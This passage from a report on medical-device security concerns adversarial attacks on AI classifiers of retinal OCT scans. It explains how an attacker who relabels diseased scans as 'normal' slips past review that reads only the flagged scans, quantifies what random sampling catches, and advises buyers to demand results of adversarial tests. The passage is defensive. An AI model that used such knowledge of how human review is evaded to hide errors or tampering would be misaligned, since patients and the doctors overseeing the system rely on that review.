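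This protection disappears if doctors read only the scans that the classifier labels as diseased. They would then catch false alarms but never see a CNV scan whose label an attacker had changed to "normal". Reading a random sample of the "normal" scans helps to reveal an attack but protects few individual patients. Suppose an attacker hides disease in 20 scans and a doctor reads a random 10% of the scans labelled normal. The doctor has an 88% chance of reading at least one of the 20, but on average reads only two.

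Review also works less well on borderline scans, where a specialist might accept either label, and it cannot reliably detect a forged scan with convincing false anatomy. Comparing the scan with the patient's earlier ones can help in both cases, because untreated CNV rarely disappears between visits.

### Public evidence on authorized OCT devices

The FDA and EU documents set out what manufacturers should do but do not establish how well any authorized OCT device withstands an attack. It remains unconfirmed whether the public summary of any such device reports an adversarial test. The FDA publishes summaries for many devices it authorizes, and a buyer can search them for terms such as "adversarial", "evasion" and "robustness". A general statement that the manufacturer tested cybersecurity is not enough, because such testing may cover passwords and network connections without altering a scan.

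A manufacturer may have run attack tests that its public summary omits, since submissions contain much more than their summaries. The buyer can ask the manufacturer for the results by label, the perturbation budget in grey levels and the attack settings, all for the software version on sale. If the manufacturer cannot supply them, the buyer should treat the device's robustness as unknown, however high its clean-image accuracy, and should not use the device to rule out disease unless a doctor also reads the scan.
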